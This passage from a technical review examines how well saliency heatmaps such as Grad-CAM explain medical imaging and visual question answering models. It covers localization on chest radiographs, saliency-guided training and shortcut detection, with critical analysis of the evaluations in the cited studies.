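More recent systems write their answers in free text, and some add a written explanation. Shourya, Dumontier and Sun (2025), in *Adapting Lightweight Vision Language Models for Radiological Visual Question Answering*, trained a small vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and built a tool for inspecting its attention. A user can pick a word of the answer, such as "narrowing", and see which parts of the image the model attended to for that word, or pick a patch of the image and see the related words.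 In their example from an X-ray study of the stomach, they picked a patch showing a blue arrow, presumably drawn to mark the finding. The model's attention to the arrow is therefore little evidence of whether it can find a narrowing on an unmarked image. The researchers had no medical expert and checked the answers themselves. The model got 15 of 50 questions about the chest right, while the larger LLaVA-Med got 19.

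*MedXplain-VQA* is the most elaborate attempt to turn a heatmap into a full explanation. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *MedXplain-VQA*, chained together five steps:

1. A vision-language model, fine-tuned on PathVQA, gives a short answer.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, rewrites the question. "What is present?" becomes a request to identify and describe the pathological structures, cellular abnormalities and diagnostic features.
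3. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap from the last layer of the first model's image encoder.
4. A program keeps every cell above a quarter of the map's peak, groups neighbouring cells, and draws boxes around the five strongest groups at most.
5. The system works through six stages of reasoning, from visual observation to clinical conclusion. Gemini 1.5 Flash then receives the image, the heatmap, the boxes, the short answer, the new question and the reasoning, and writes an explanation of about 57 words.

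The whole process takes 24 to 28 seconds per image. Nguyen and colleagues report that it consistently finds three to five medically relevant regions. However, in the fourth step the program measures each map against its own peak, so it is very likely to mark some regions in any image. Even a map of a normal slide, or one unrelated to the answer, would usually produce boxes.

A larger difficulty is that one model produces the short answer and the heatmap, while Gemini, which is given the image, writes the explanation. The separate VQA model and the tube-reading classifier had the same problem, except that here the second model's input also includes the heatmap. The combination could still be useful to a student of pathology.

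The evaluation used 500 images and questions from PathVQA, 100 for each of five versions of the system. Nguyen and colleagues did not report whether the answers were correct. They computed a composite score that rose from 0.378 for the basic system to 0.683 for the best one, which has the reasoning stages. Since they give the weights, it is possible to work out where the gain of 0.305 came from:

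| Item | Weight | Basic system | Best system | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terms | 25% | 0.386 | 0.435 | 0.012 |
| Coherence | 25% | 0.802 | 0.892 | 0.022 |
| Clinical structure | 20% | 0.403 | 0.370 | −0.007 |
| Attention quality | 15% | none | 0.959 | 0.144 |
| Reasoning confidence | 15% | none | 0.890 | 0.134 |

About nine-tenths of the gain comes from the last two items, on which the basic system gets zero because it has no heatmap and no reasoning stages. The score therefore mostly shows that the researchers added these parts. The same problem affects their finding that rewording the question brought the largest first improvement, 0.186, because the heatmap was added at the same step and accounts for 0.144 of it.

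The confidence value is also odd. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a weighted harmonic mean of the confidence in the six stages, but their formula divides six, not one, by the weighted sum. With weights that add up to one, six stages at 0.89 would give 5.34. The code presumably does something else. Nobody compared the confidence with how often the system was right.

No pathologist reviewed the explanations or the maps, which the paper acknowledges as a critical gap. The one worked example is a cross-section of a heart with five boxes. The written answer identifies the heart, mentions that the myocardium is visible, and lists what can't be assessed because the field of view is limited, but it doesn't refer to any of the five boxed regions.

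*Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (Nguezet, Fute and colleagues, 2026) compares heatmaps with expert outlines, though for a brain tumour classifier and not for VQA. The system turns a heatmap into an outline of the tumour, uses an anatomical atlas to identify the brain regions inside it, and passes their names to a language model that writes a report. The classifier was right on 96% of the test scans, but the outlines made with Grad-CAM had a Dice score of only 0.248. This score is twice the overlapping area divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match scores 1. Outlines made with Grad-CAM++, a later variant, reached 0.384.

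Even these numbers are too favourable, because the researchers set the brightness threshold separately for each scan to best match the true tumour outline, which isn't available for a new patient. With so little overlap, the regions identified from the atlas may well include some that the tumour does not touch, and the language model will then describe them fluently. The tests that Nguezet and colleagues chose for the reports would not catch this mistake, because they measure variety of vocabulary, readability and the flow between sentences.

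### Using the map during training

When a model's heatmap highlights the wrong part of an image, researchers can try to correct it by training the model further. HINT and SCR used this approach on photographs with mixed results, and researchers have now tried it on chest radiographs.

Wu and Liu (2025), in *Saliency Guided Longitudinal Medical Visual Question Answering*, used heatmaps to decide what a VQA model sees. Their questions concern two radiographs of the same patient from different dates, and ask what has changed. The data come from Medical-Diff-VQA, which has about 164,000 such examples. The system first shifts and scales the newer image slightly to line it up with the older one. A language model then picks one clinical keyword from the answer, such as the name of a disease, and Grad-CAM makes a map for that keyword on each radiograph. At every position the system takes the larger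 of the two values and multiplies both images by the result:

S = max(S_new, S_old)

new image′ = S ⊙ new image, old image′ = S ⊙ old image

The model then answers from the darkened images. Sharing one mask makes sense for this task because, if a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) has cleared up, only the older image has anything to highlight, but the model still needs the same area of the newer one.

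During training, the keyword comes from the correct answer. In use, the correct answer isn't available, so the model drafts an answer from the full images, takes the keyword from the draft, and answers again. If the draft names the wrong disease, the mask will tend to hide the evidence for the right one. The training masks may also reveal information about the correct answer, since it determined which parts of the image stayed bright.

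Wu and Liu used several measures of shared wording to compare the generated answers with reference answers. On BLEU-4, which counts matching runs of up to four words, their model scored 0.341 and the best earlier model scored 0.537. Their model scored lower than the four strongest earlier models on every measure except METEOR, which gives credit for related word forms. On METEOR it scored 0.651, while those four scored at most 0.395. Wu and Liu attribute the low scores partly to components without medical pretraining. It is unknown whether the masks helped, because the study did not compare them with unmasked images or random masks. Wu and Liu describe the study as ongoing and leave such tests for later.

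The other approach adds a penalty to the training loss, as HINT did. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained classifiers for seven findings on VinDr-CXR, a collection of chest radiographs on which radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities. These models output a label and don't answer questions. The loss is

loss = classification loss + α·(1 − share of the hot area inside the boxes)

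where α sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers combined eight versions of the loss with four values of α, which for seven findings makes 224 models.

Median accuracy stayed about the same as α rose from 0.25 to 1, although the average fell slightly and some models lost more accuracy than others. With higher α, a larger share of the maps' total brightness fell inside the boxes, but the maps reached fewer of the boxes. Ordinary training without the penalty gave diffuse maps that reached many boxes but also a lot of healthy tissue. A radiologist who wants every lesion marked would therefore prefer a different setting from one who wants few false highlights.

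The penalty counts the brightest half of the map as the hot area. A box that covers a tenth of the image can hold at most a fifth of that area, so the penalty stays high for a small lesion even if the map is perfect.

A second paper, *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026), changed this rule to count only places with at least half of the map's peak value. It also changed how the penalty handles radiographs that show several diseases. If the penalty pooled all the boxes, a map for "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) could highlight a pleural effusion without being penalized. The new method therefore makes a separate Grad-CAM map for each abnormality present and compares it only with that abnormality's boxes. It averages the penalties within each abnormality first, so that common findings do not dominate.

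They trained four networks on 12,000 radiographs with 14 abnormalities and tested them on 1,500. The table compares results without the penalty and with the full penalty (α = 1). F1 combines missed findings and false alarms into one score, where 1 is best.

| Network | Share of map inside the boxes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 |
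| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 |

Most of the change in the maps came with the weakest penalty, α = 0.1, at which the share for EfficientNet-B1 reached 0.553. The changes in F1 are small, and some could be due to chance because each setting had only one training run. The paper also shows that the maps did poorly where a box was much smaller than one heatmap cell. On one radiograph of an enlarged heart, part of the highlight fell on the black border around the image.

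The researchers used Grad-CAM both as the training target and as the test, and they caution that better alignment does not establish faithfulness. They were less careful in their earlier paper, where they called the same kind of overlap "spatial faithfulness". Alignment could improve without faithfulness because each cell of a late feature map draws on a wide area of the image. A network could learn to carry the evidence from a chest tube into the cells inside the box, and its heatmap would then look right even though the label still depended on the tube.

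Neither paper reports a control with irrelevant or random boxes, the test that overturned the claims for HINT and SCR. Random boxes would presumably not move the maps onto the disease, so the control matters mainly for the F1 scores. If ViT-B/16 also improved from 0.617 to about 0.654 with random boxes, the radiologists' boxes would not be the reason for the improvement. Testing whether the networks now rely on the disease would require covering the boxed area and, separately, an equally large area elsewhere, then comparing how much each lowers the score before and after the new training.

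## How well do heatmaps locate disease on radiographs?

When Faruqui and Dubey trained their networks in the ordinary way, only 5% to 14% of the heatmaps' brightness fell inside the boxes radiologists had drawn. Part of the difficulty comes from the radiographs.

### Why radiographs are harder than photographs

A chest radiograph projects the full depth of the chest onto one plane, whereas in a photograph a nearer object hides whatever is behind it. The ribs, blood vessels, heart and diaphragm therefore overlap with the lungs on a radiograph, and a nodule behind a rib may change the brightness there only slightly.

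Many findings also lack a clear outline. Most people would trace a cat in much the same way, but radiologists have to judge where a hazy opacity ends. Pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) can spread through both lungs without a definite border.

Other findings are very small. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) used one dataset of pet photographs and one of radiographs with pneumothorax. The outlined animal covered 29.7% of the image on average, and the outlined pneumothorax covered 1.4%.

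Radiologists also identify pneumothorax partly by a strip at the edge of the chest where the normal lung markings are absent. A network can learn a feature map that responds to this empty strip, but the ribs next to it, or a chest tube, have much more distinctive patterns.

### What a coarse grid allows

Studies of localization mostly use two scores. Intersection over union (IoU) compares the marked area with the expert's outline:

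IoU = area inside both / area inside at least one

The overlap score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two areas don't overlap. The hit rate is the share of images on which the hottest point of the heatmap falls inside the expert's outline. It ignores the size and shape of the highlighted area.

Suppose a radiograph is 2,240 pixels wide, each pixel covers 0.15 mm, and the software shrinks the image to 448 pixels. On a 14 by 14 grid, each cell then covers 32 pixels of the small image. That is 160 pixels of the original, or 24 mm. A square nodule 10 mm wide has an area of 100 mm², and a cell has an area of 576 mm². If the nodule lies inside one cell and the heatmap marks exactly that cell, the score is

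IoU = 100 / 576 ≈ 0.17

No set of whole cells can give a higher IoU than this for such a nodule. If the nodule sits where four cells meet and the heatmap marks all four, the IoU is 0.04. Software usually blends neighbouring cells when it enlarges the map, so a strict threshold can leave a spot smaller than a cell, which can raise the IoU. But blending adds no information about where in the cell the nodule is.

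The hit rate is a more lenient measure, but imprecise heatmaps lower it too. Suppose the hottest point is at the centre of the right cell, and the nodule is equally likely to be anywhere within that cell. The chance that the point falls on the nodule is 10/14 in each direction, or about half overall, since (10/14)² ≈ 0.51. An enlarged heart 150 mm wide and 120 mm high has the area of about 31 cells, so the same imprecision matters much less.

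### Heatmaps compared with radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured how much less accurately heatmaps locate disease than radiologists do, and several later studies have reused their data. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest radiographs from Stanford Hospital, and tested the networks on 668 radiographs from 500 other patients.

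The study compared seven methods. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM combine feature maps, but Eigen-CAM does not use a class score. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation work backward from the score, dividing it among the inputs of each layer until they reach the pixels. The seventh method was occlusion.

The test covered ten findings:

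- airspace opacity, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), edema and lung lesions;
- pleural effusion and pneumothorax;
- cardiomegaly and an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central part of the chest);
- support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others then outlined the same findings and marked the single most representative point of each, which gave a human benchmark. Both groups knew which findings were present, so they only had to locate them. The benchmark measures agreement between radiologists, which was far from perfect. Their highest average IoU was 0.720, for cardiomegaly.

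Saporta and colleagues scored the heatmaps only on images where the network had correctly detected the finding, to make the comparison fair. Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination, but across the ten findings its average IoU was 24% below the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% below. These are relative differences, so a hit rate of 50% would be 29% below one of 70%.

The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists varied a lot between findings. It was widest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76% lower and its hit rate 66% lower. For support devices, the network was excellent at detecting that a device was present, but the heatmap's hottest point fell on a device in only 35.5% of cases. Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists on atelectasis and consolidation, more than twice as high for consolidation. This probably reflects differences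 in how radiologists outline these findings as much as Grad-CAM's performance. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding.

A radiologist who reviewed the heatmaps noticed that they were often too large and crossed clear anatomical boundaries. When a finding appeared in several places, the map often covered them all with one large patch. Measurements mostly support these observations. Saporta and colleagues scaled each property of a finding, such as its size, from 0 to 1 and fitted a separate line for each. Predicted IoU rose by 0.57 from the smallest examples of a finding to the largest. It fell by 0.43 from the most compact examples to the most elongated, and by 0.26 from those that best filled a rectangle to those that filled it least. Because each line includes only one property, these effects may overlap. A pneumothorax, for instance, is often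 both small and elongated.

Heatmaps also overlapped better with the reference when the network was more confident. The rank correlation was 0.285 over all findings and 0.69 for pleural effusion. Saporta and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may be safer to use alongside confident positive predictions. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the analysis included images where the network was wrong. The researchers also blanked the map whenever the predicted probability was below a chosen level, so a low probability could automatically produce an IoU of zero. When they instead measured localization by hits on correctly detected findings, it was related to confidence for only four of the ten findings.

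### Is the model or the map at fault?

A heatmap can score low because the model relied on the wrong evidence, such as a chest tube, and the heatmap showed this accurately. It can also score low because the model relied on the disease but the heatmap marked the wrong place, or because both failed. Saporta and colleagues point out that their scores cannot distinguish between these cases. They worry most that a hospital might reject a sound model because of a bad heatmap.

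It would help to test the model with the outlined area covered, a test that Faruqui and Dubey's networks also still need. If the model's score falls a lot when the area is covered, the error is probably in the heatmap.

A good score can also mislead, because some findings are nearly always in the same place. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) drew an 8-by-8 grid over the radiographs of Saporta and colleagues and asked general-purpose language models which cell best showed a given finding. For cardiomegaly, GPT-4 consistently chose cells near the centre and was right 89.1% of the time. The heart is near the centre of most chest radiographs, so someone could do well with that answer without seeing the image. The artificial central map in the study by Das and colleagues beat attention models on photographs for a similar reason. A localization score is therefore hard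 to interpret without a baseline that always guesses the usual place.

### An average location and a trained localizer

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) included a baseline that depends on neither the test image nor the classifier. They averaged all the expert outlines in their training and validation data and used the result as the "heatmap" for every test image.

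Arun and colleagues tested eight heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels. They applied these methods to classifiers that had learned only from labels. They also made a demanding comparison, between the heatmaps and networks trained to locate disease. For pneumothorax they trained a U-Net, which learns to outline a finding from examples, and for pneumonia a RetinaNet, which learns to draw boxes.

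The researchers treated every pixel as a yes-or-no decision. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the expert's region, and recall is the share of that region that the map marks. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes both across all brightness thresholds for marking a pixel, and a perfect score is 1.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
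| Average location | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Trained localizer | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI did significantly better than a fixed picture of where the disease usually is. Grad-CAM did about as well as the fixed picture for pneumothorax and worse for pneumonia.

The trained localizers did best on both tasks, and Arun and colleagues recommend using one whenever the aim is to locate disease. This is sensible, but a U-Net, like a separate VQA model, doesn't explain the classifier. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that heatmaps were not designed to outline disease, but tested them on it because clinical researchers were using them that way.

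XRAI also failed the weight-randomization test on both datasets, whereas Grad-CAM passed on both. A method passed if randomizing the network changed its map at least as much as switching to a different radiograph did. So although XRAI located disease best, its maps depended less clearly than Grad-CAM's on what the classifier had learned. Guided backpropagation also passed, although it had failed in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, so the result depends on how the test is set up.

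Arun and colleagues then tested whether heatmaps stay the same when a classifier is retrained. They compared maps from two separately trained copies of one network, and maps from two different architectures, using a structural similarity score where 1 means identical. For pneumothorax, maps from the two copies scored 0.643 with XRAI but only 0.176 with SmoothGrad. The best score between architectures was 0.487, while two U-Nets scored 0.976. For pneumonia, XRAI's maps from two copies scored 0.836, slightly higher than the two RetinaNets at 0.802.

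Grad-CAM scored below 0.5 in both comparisons for pneumothorax and above 0.5 in both for pneumonia. A hospital that retrained its pneumothorax classifier might therefore see quite different heatmaps for the same patients. Both sets of heatmaps could still be right, because two networks may rely on different evidence, and a faithful method should then produce different maps. The U-Nets also have an advantage in this test because their output is blank over most of the image, and two blank areas match perfectly.

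### Newer models and methods

The gap has not closed since 2022. For *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested Grad-CAM against the outlines of Saporta and colleagues and on radiographs from two hospitals in Hanoi. The table combines their results on the Saporta outlines with the results of Gosai and colleagues, who quote the 2022 figures for comparison.

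| Study and method | Hit rate | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Saporta and colleagues: Grad-CAM, DenseNet-121 | 59.9% | 80.1% |
| Gosai and colleagues: GPT-5 | 49.7% | 80.1% |
| Gosai and colleagues: GPT-4 | 39.1% | 80.1% |
| Gosai and colleagues: MedGemma (27 billion parameters) | 17.7% | 80.1% |
| Chapagai and colleagues: Grad-CAM, DenseNet-121 | 57.5% | 88.8% |
| Chapagai and colleagues: Grad-CAM, vision transformer | 38.1% | 88.8% |

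The radiologists' rates differ because the studies chose different findings and averaged them differently. The language models named a grid cell instead of producing a heatmap, and choosing cells at random would have scored 11.9%. These models have since been replaced, so their scores only show how models performed in 2025. Most of GPT-5's mistakes were near misses or in a plausible part of the chest. Only 6.3% of its answers were anatomically implausible, such as one that placed a pneumothorax in the patient's shoulder.

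Results again differed widely between findings, which the average does not show. On the NIH radiographs, the hottest point of the DenseNet's heatmap was inside the radiologist's box for 96.4% of enlarged hearts. On the radiographs from Hanoi, it was inside the box for 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening. The vision transformer's hottest point was never inside the box for a pneumothorax on the NIH radiographs.

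This pattern also appears in models trained on both images and text. In *XBench*, Luo, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that score how well an image matches a short text, such as the name of a disease. They made heatmaps from either the attention between text and image or the similarity of each image region to the text. The best model, CARZero, had a hit rate of 99% for cardiomegaly on one dataset but 24% for nodules.

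For pneumothorax, CARZero scored 43% on that dataset and less than 6% on another. One likely reason is that the first dataset marks the disease with boxes and the second with exact outlines. A box around a thin, curved strip of air also contains a good deal of lung, and a point there counts as a hit. Scores from studies that use boxes therefore can't be compared with scores from studies that use outlines.

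Among the seven models, those that recognised diseases better also located them better. Luo and colleagues found that this pattern does not hold for each finding, since the models could recognise pneumothorax and nodules well but still locate them poorly.

Larger networks don't solve the problem either. Cedro and Chlebus tested eleven, from 7 million to 303 million parameters, with five explanation methods. If the expert's outline contained 700 pixels, they took the heatmap's 700 highest-scoring pixels and calculated the share inside it. A random heatmap's average score would equal the fraction of the image inside the outline, about 0.014 for pneumothorax. Grad-CAM scored between 0.009 and 0.024, close to chance. The largest network scored 0.016 and the smallest 0.024.

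Yet most of these networks detected pneumothorax fairly well. Given one radiograph with pneumothorax and one without, they ranked the one with it higher in 77% to 87% of cases. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the outline, but also caution that a small error in position greatly lowers the score when the target is so small.

Models designed for localization have brought more progress. *CLARiTy* (2025) presents a vision transformer that locates findings without Grad-CAM. The model beat the earlier methods it was compared with on the NIH boxes, most clearly for nodules and masses. For masses it scored 0.326, against 0.118 for an earlier model at the same image resolution. The last step, which turns a map into a box, worked better at other hospitals after the researchers refitted it on images from those hospitals. A hospital would therefore need some annotated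 radiographs of its own to refit this step.

Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a 35% increase in IoU over the previous version for locating anatomy on chest radiographs, but a model that can put a box around the left lung may still be unable to find a nodule in it.

### Favourable reviews of heatmaps

Some studies report much better results. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), Grad-CAM reached an average IoU of 0.72 with the lesions that radiologists had outlined, and a hit rate of 91% on 912 images. The few lesions it missed were mostly smaller than 3 mm or faint. This result doesn't carry over to radiographs, because a CT image shows a thin slice of the body, so the ribs and heart don't lie over the lesion as they can on a radiograph.

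Most of the favourable evidence for radiographs comes from selected examples. *Deep Mining Generation of Lung Cancer Malignancy Models from Chest X-ray Images* (2021) compares Grad-CAM maps with radiologists' boxes on a selection of images and finds a good match overall, but a poor one for nodules in the networks without an attention mechanism. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* (2024), a study of tuberculosis screening, shows that Grad-CAM and XRAI mostly mark similar regions. It includes five radiographs that the model correctly classified as abnormal and five that it misclassified as abnormal. The two methods also mostly agreed on the misclassified radiographs, so their agreement does not indicate that the model is right.

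Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PulmoX-Net*, included a clinician review of 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps. Their network sorts chest radiographs into nine categories and classified 89% of the test images correctly. The review covered only correctly classified images.

A review of only correct answers can show whether the highlighted areas look medically reasonable when the model is right. It could also expose a model that often gets the right answer from an odd place, such as a label in the corner. It cannot show whether a heatmap would alert a doctor to a wrong answer. If clinicians approved of 90 maps out of 100, they might also approve of 90 out of 100 for misclassified images, in which case their approval would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The categories also make approval easier. One of them, "increased radiopacity conditions", covers anything that makes part of the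 chest look whiter, so many places could count as relevant.

Clinicians may also approve of a map for reasons unrelated to the model. In the study by Wollek and colleagues, for example, readers found fake heatmaps useful. A better review would mix correct and incorrect classifications without telling clinicians which are which, and include some maps from other patients or from a randomized network.

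Chapagai and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers on a large scale, though with a computed score in place of clinicians. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that their networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and the hospital. For each flag, they calculated how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest:

E = share of the heatmap's brightness inside the chest / share of the image that the chest occupies

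A map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1. The DenseNet's maps typically had an E of around 1.6, both for correct flags and for false alarms.

They then paired correct flags with false alarms and calculated how often the correct flag had the higher value. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Score for the DenseNet's flags | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap's concentration on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
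| Model's own confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The heatmaps helped only in Hanoi, and even there they helped less than the model's confidence did. Much of the benefit there came from the mix of findings that the network flagged. Within a single finding, the typical value in Hanoi was 0.53. When Chapagai and colleagues added the heatmap score to an error detector based on confidence and calibrated on NIH data, detection never improved by more than 0.011 at any hospital, and it became slightly worse in Hanoi.

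The plausibility score is a crude substitute for a radiologist's judgement, because a highlight on the wrong lung counts as fully plausible. A radiologist would notice the error, at least when the disease is visible elsewhere. But if the patient has no disease, there is no correct location to compare the heatmap with, and a false alarm can still come with a neat highlight over the lung.

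## Can a heatmap reveal that a model relies on the wrong cue?

A heatmap that misses the disease can still be useful. If a pneumonia classifier's heatmap is brightest over a letter in the corner of the radiograph, a user has reason to suspect a shortcut. Such maps have helped researchers find real shortcuts, though in the best-known cases the researchers needed other tests to establish that the model relied on them.

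### Shortcuts that heatmaps helped to find

Selvaraju and colleagues gave an early example with photographs. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. The network did well on further images from the search engine but scored only 82% in a later test. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair, and it misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same, the retrained network scored 90%.

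The heatmaps gave a useful clue here, but a highlighted face does not show that gender was the cue, since almost any network might respond to faces in pictures of people. The pattern of mistakes and the count of the training images are better evidence. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the 90% score comes from "a more balanced test set", which may not be the set on which the first network scored 82%.

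The best-known example on radiographs is a pneumonia-detection network described in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained it on radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital and the NIH. About 34% of the Mount Sinai radiographs had the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the hospital alone predicts the label fairly well. Ranking radiographs by hospital, without using the image, gave an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is the chance that a radiograph with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without, and guessing gives 0.5.

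To find out which parts of a radiograph reveal its hospital, they trained another network to identify the hospital. It was correct for over 99.9% of the radiographs from these two hospitals. Its heatmaps, made in the same way as CAM, were brightest over the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right. The heatmaps show that the token was available as a shortcut, but they don't show that the pneumonia network used it, because they explain only the network that identifies hospitals.

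The evidence about the pneumonia network came from testing it elsewhere. Its AUC was 0.931 on new radiographs from the two training hospitals combined but 0.815 on radiographs from Indiana. Within each training hospital, where recognising the hospital doesn't help, it was only 0.805 and 0.733. Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals:

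| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai, NIH) | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9%, 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9%, 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the shortcut became more useful in training, the network looked better on radiographs from the training hospitals but seemed to do worse on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the radiographs from there showed pneumonia, but the gap in the last row is far too large to be due to chance.

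DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested their suspicions more directly by altering the images. They copied the design of several published COVID-19 detectors, which took their positive and negative radiographs from different sources. The positives came mostly from figures in scientific papers, and the negatives came from the NIH. Any feature that distinguished the sources therefore also predicted the label. The networks lost half their performance on radiographs from hospitals in Spain.

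DeGrave and colleagues made their heatmaps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that compares the image with many reference images instead of a blank one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, the bottom corners of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. This multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most a handful had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image multiplied the odds by about 700.

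Testing a network at a new hospital doesn't expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If more men than women have the disease at both the old and new hospitals, a network that relies on the patient's sex will do better than guessing at both. The marker swap avoids this problem because it changes the suspected cue and leaves the patient the same.

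### Cues that a heatmap cannot separate from the disease

A heatmap can separate two cues only if they are in different places. A marker in the corner is an easy case because it is far from the lungs.

The tip of a chest drain often lies in the air that the drain is meant to remove. Where the tube crosses other parts of the chest, a heatmap can reveal that the network relies on it, as in some of Wollek and colleagues' examples. Near the tip, however, a single cell of a coarse map may contain the tube, the edge of the lung and the air, so a bright cell there would look the same whether the network had learned to recognize the tube or the disease. A network that has learned to recognize the tube may miss patients who haven't been treated yet, as Zech and colleagues point out. Comparing how often the network detects a pneumothorax with and without a drain would be more informative than the heatmap.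 *Detecting shortcuts in medical images* (2023) provides drain annotations for a set of pneumothorax images, which makes this comparison possible.

Other cues are spread over the whole image. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH radiographs into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The token stood out on the heatmaps only because the researchers had subtracted the average value of each map. Someone who saw one of these maps might cover the token and consider the problem solved, although the model could still identify the hospital from most of the remaining image.

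The same study found that a network could tell without mistakes whether an image came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

A network that relies on contrast could measure it at the border between the lungs and the ribs, so its heatmap could look as if the network were examining the lungs carefully. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* avoids this problem by testing the data. It uses networks that each detect one property of an image, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others, that property is a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both possible shortcuts in COVIDx,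 a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, test the model itself. They blur the lungs to weaken texture, shuffle them in 16 tiles to disturb shape, or halve their brightness, and record how much each change lowers the score. They then train the network to make the three drops more equal. This training raised its F1 score from 0.899 to 0.931, but the test images came from the same mixed collection as the training images, so the network could still have relied on features tied to an image's source. It is also unclear why a sound network should depend equally on texture, shape and brightness.

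### Whether a better map means a better model

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) came to doubt their initial assumption that a misplaced heatmap is a symptom of a shortcut. If it is, training that removes the shortcut should also move the heatmap.

They built shortcuts into two sets of chest radiographs. In the cardiomegaly training data, 90% of the patients with the disease came from a Spanish hospital and 10% from the NIH, and the test data reversed these shares. For pneumonia, the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam, front to back or back to front, and its link to the disease was also reversed for the test. The ordinary network's AUC on pneumonia was 0.76 without the shortcut and 0.20 with it, much worse than guessing, because the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer in the test data.

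Viviano and colleagues then tried several ways of training the network to rely on the region that experts had marked. GradMask penalises gradients outside the region, much like the penalty of Faruqui and Dubey. A simpler method shuffles all the pixels outside the region during training. ActDiff shows the network both the intact and the shuffled image, and penalises differences between its internal activations. The table gives the pneumonia results, with the overlap (IoU) between the experts' boxes and heatmaps made from plain gradients:

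| Training | AUC | Overlap with the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled pixels | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |

GradMask produced the best maps, which overlapped with the boxes as much as those of an ordinary network trained without the shortcut, but its diagnoses were no better than guesses. ActDiff gave the best diagnoses, but its maps overlapped with the boxes slightly less than the flawed network's did. For cardiomegaly, ActDiff raised the overlap from 0.40 to 0.62 but the AUC only from 0.70 to 0.73.

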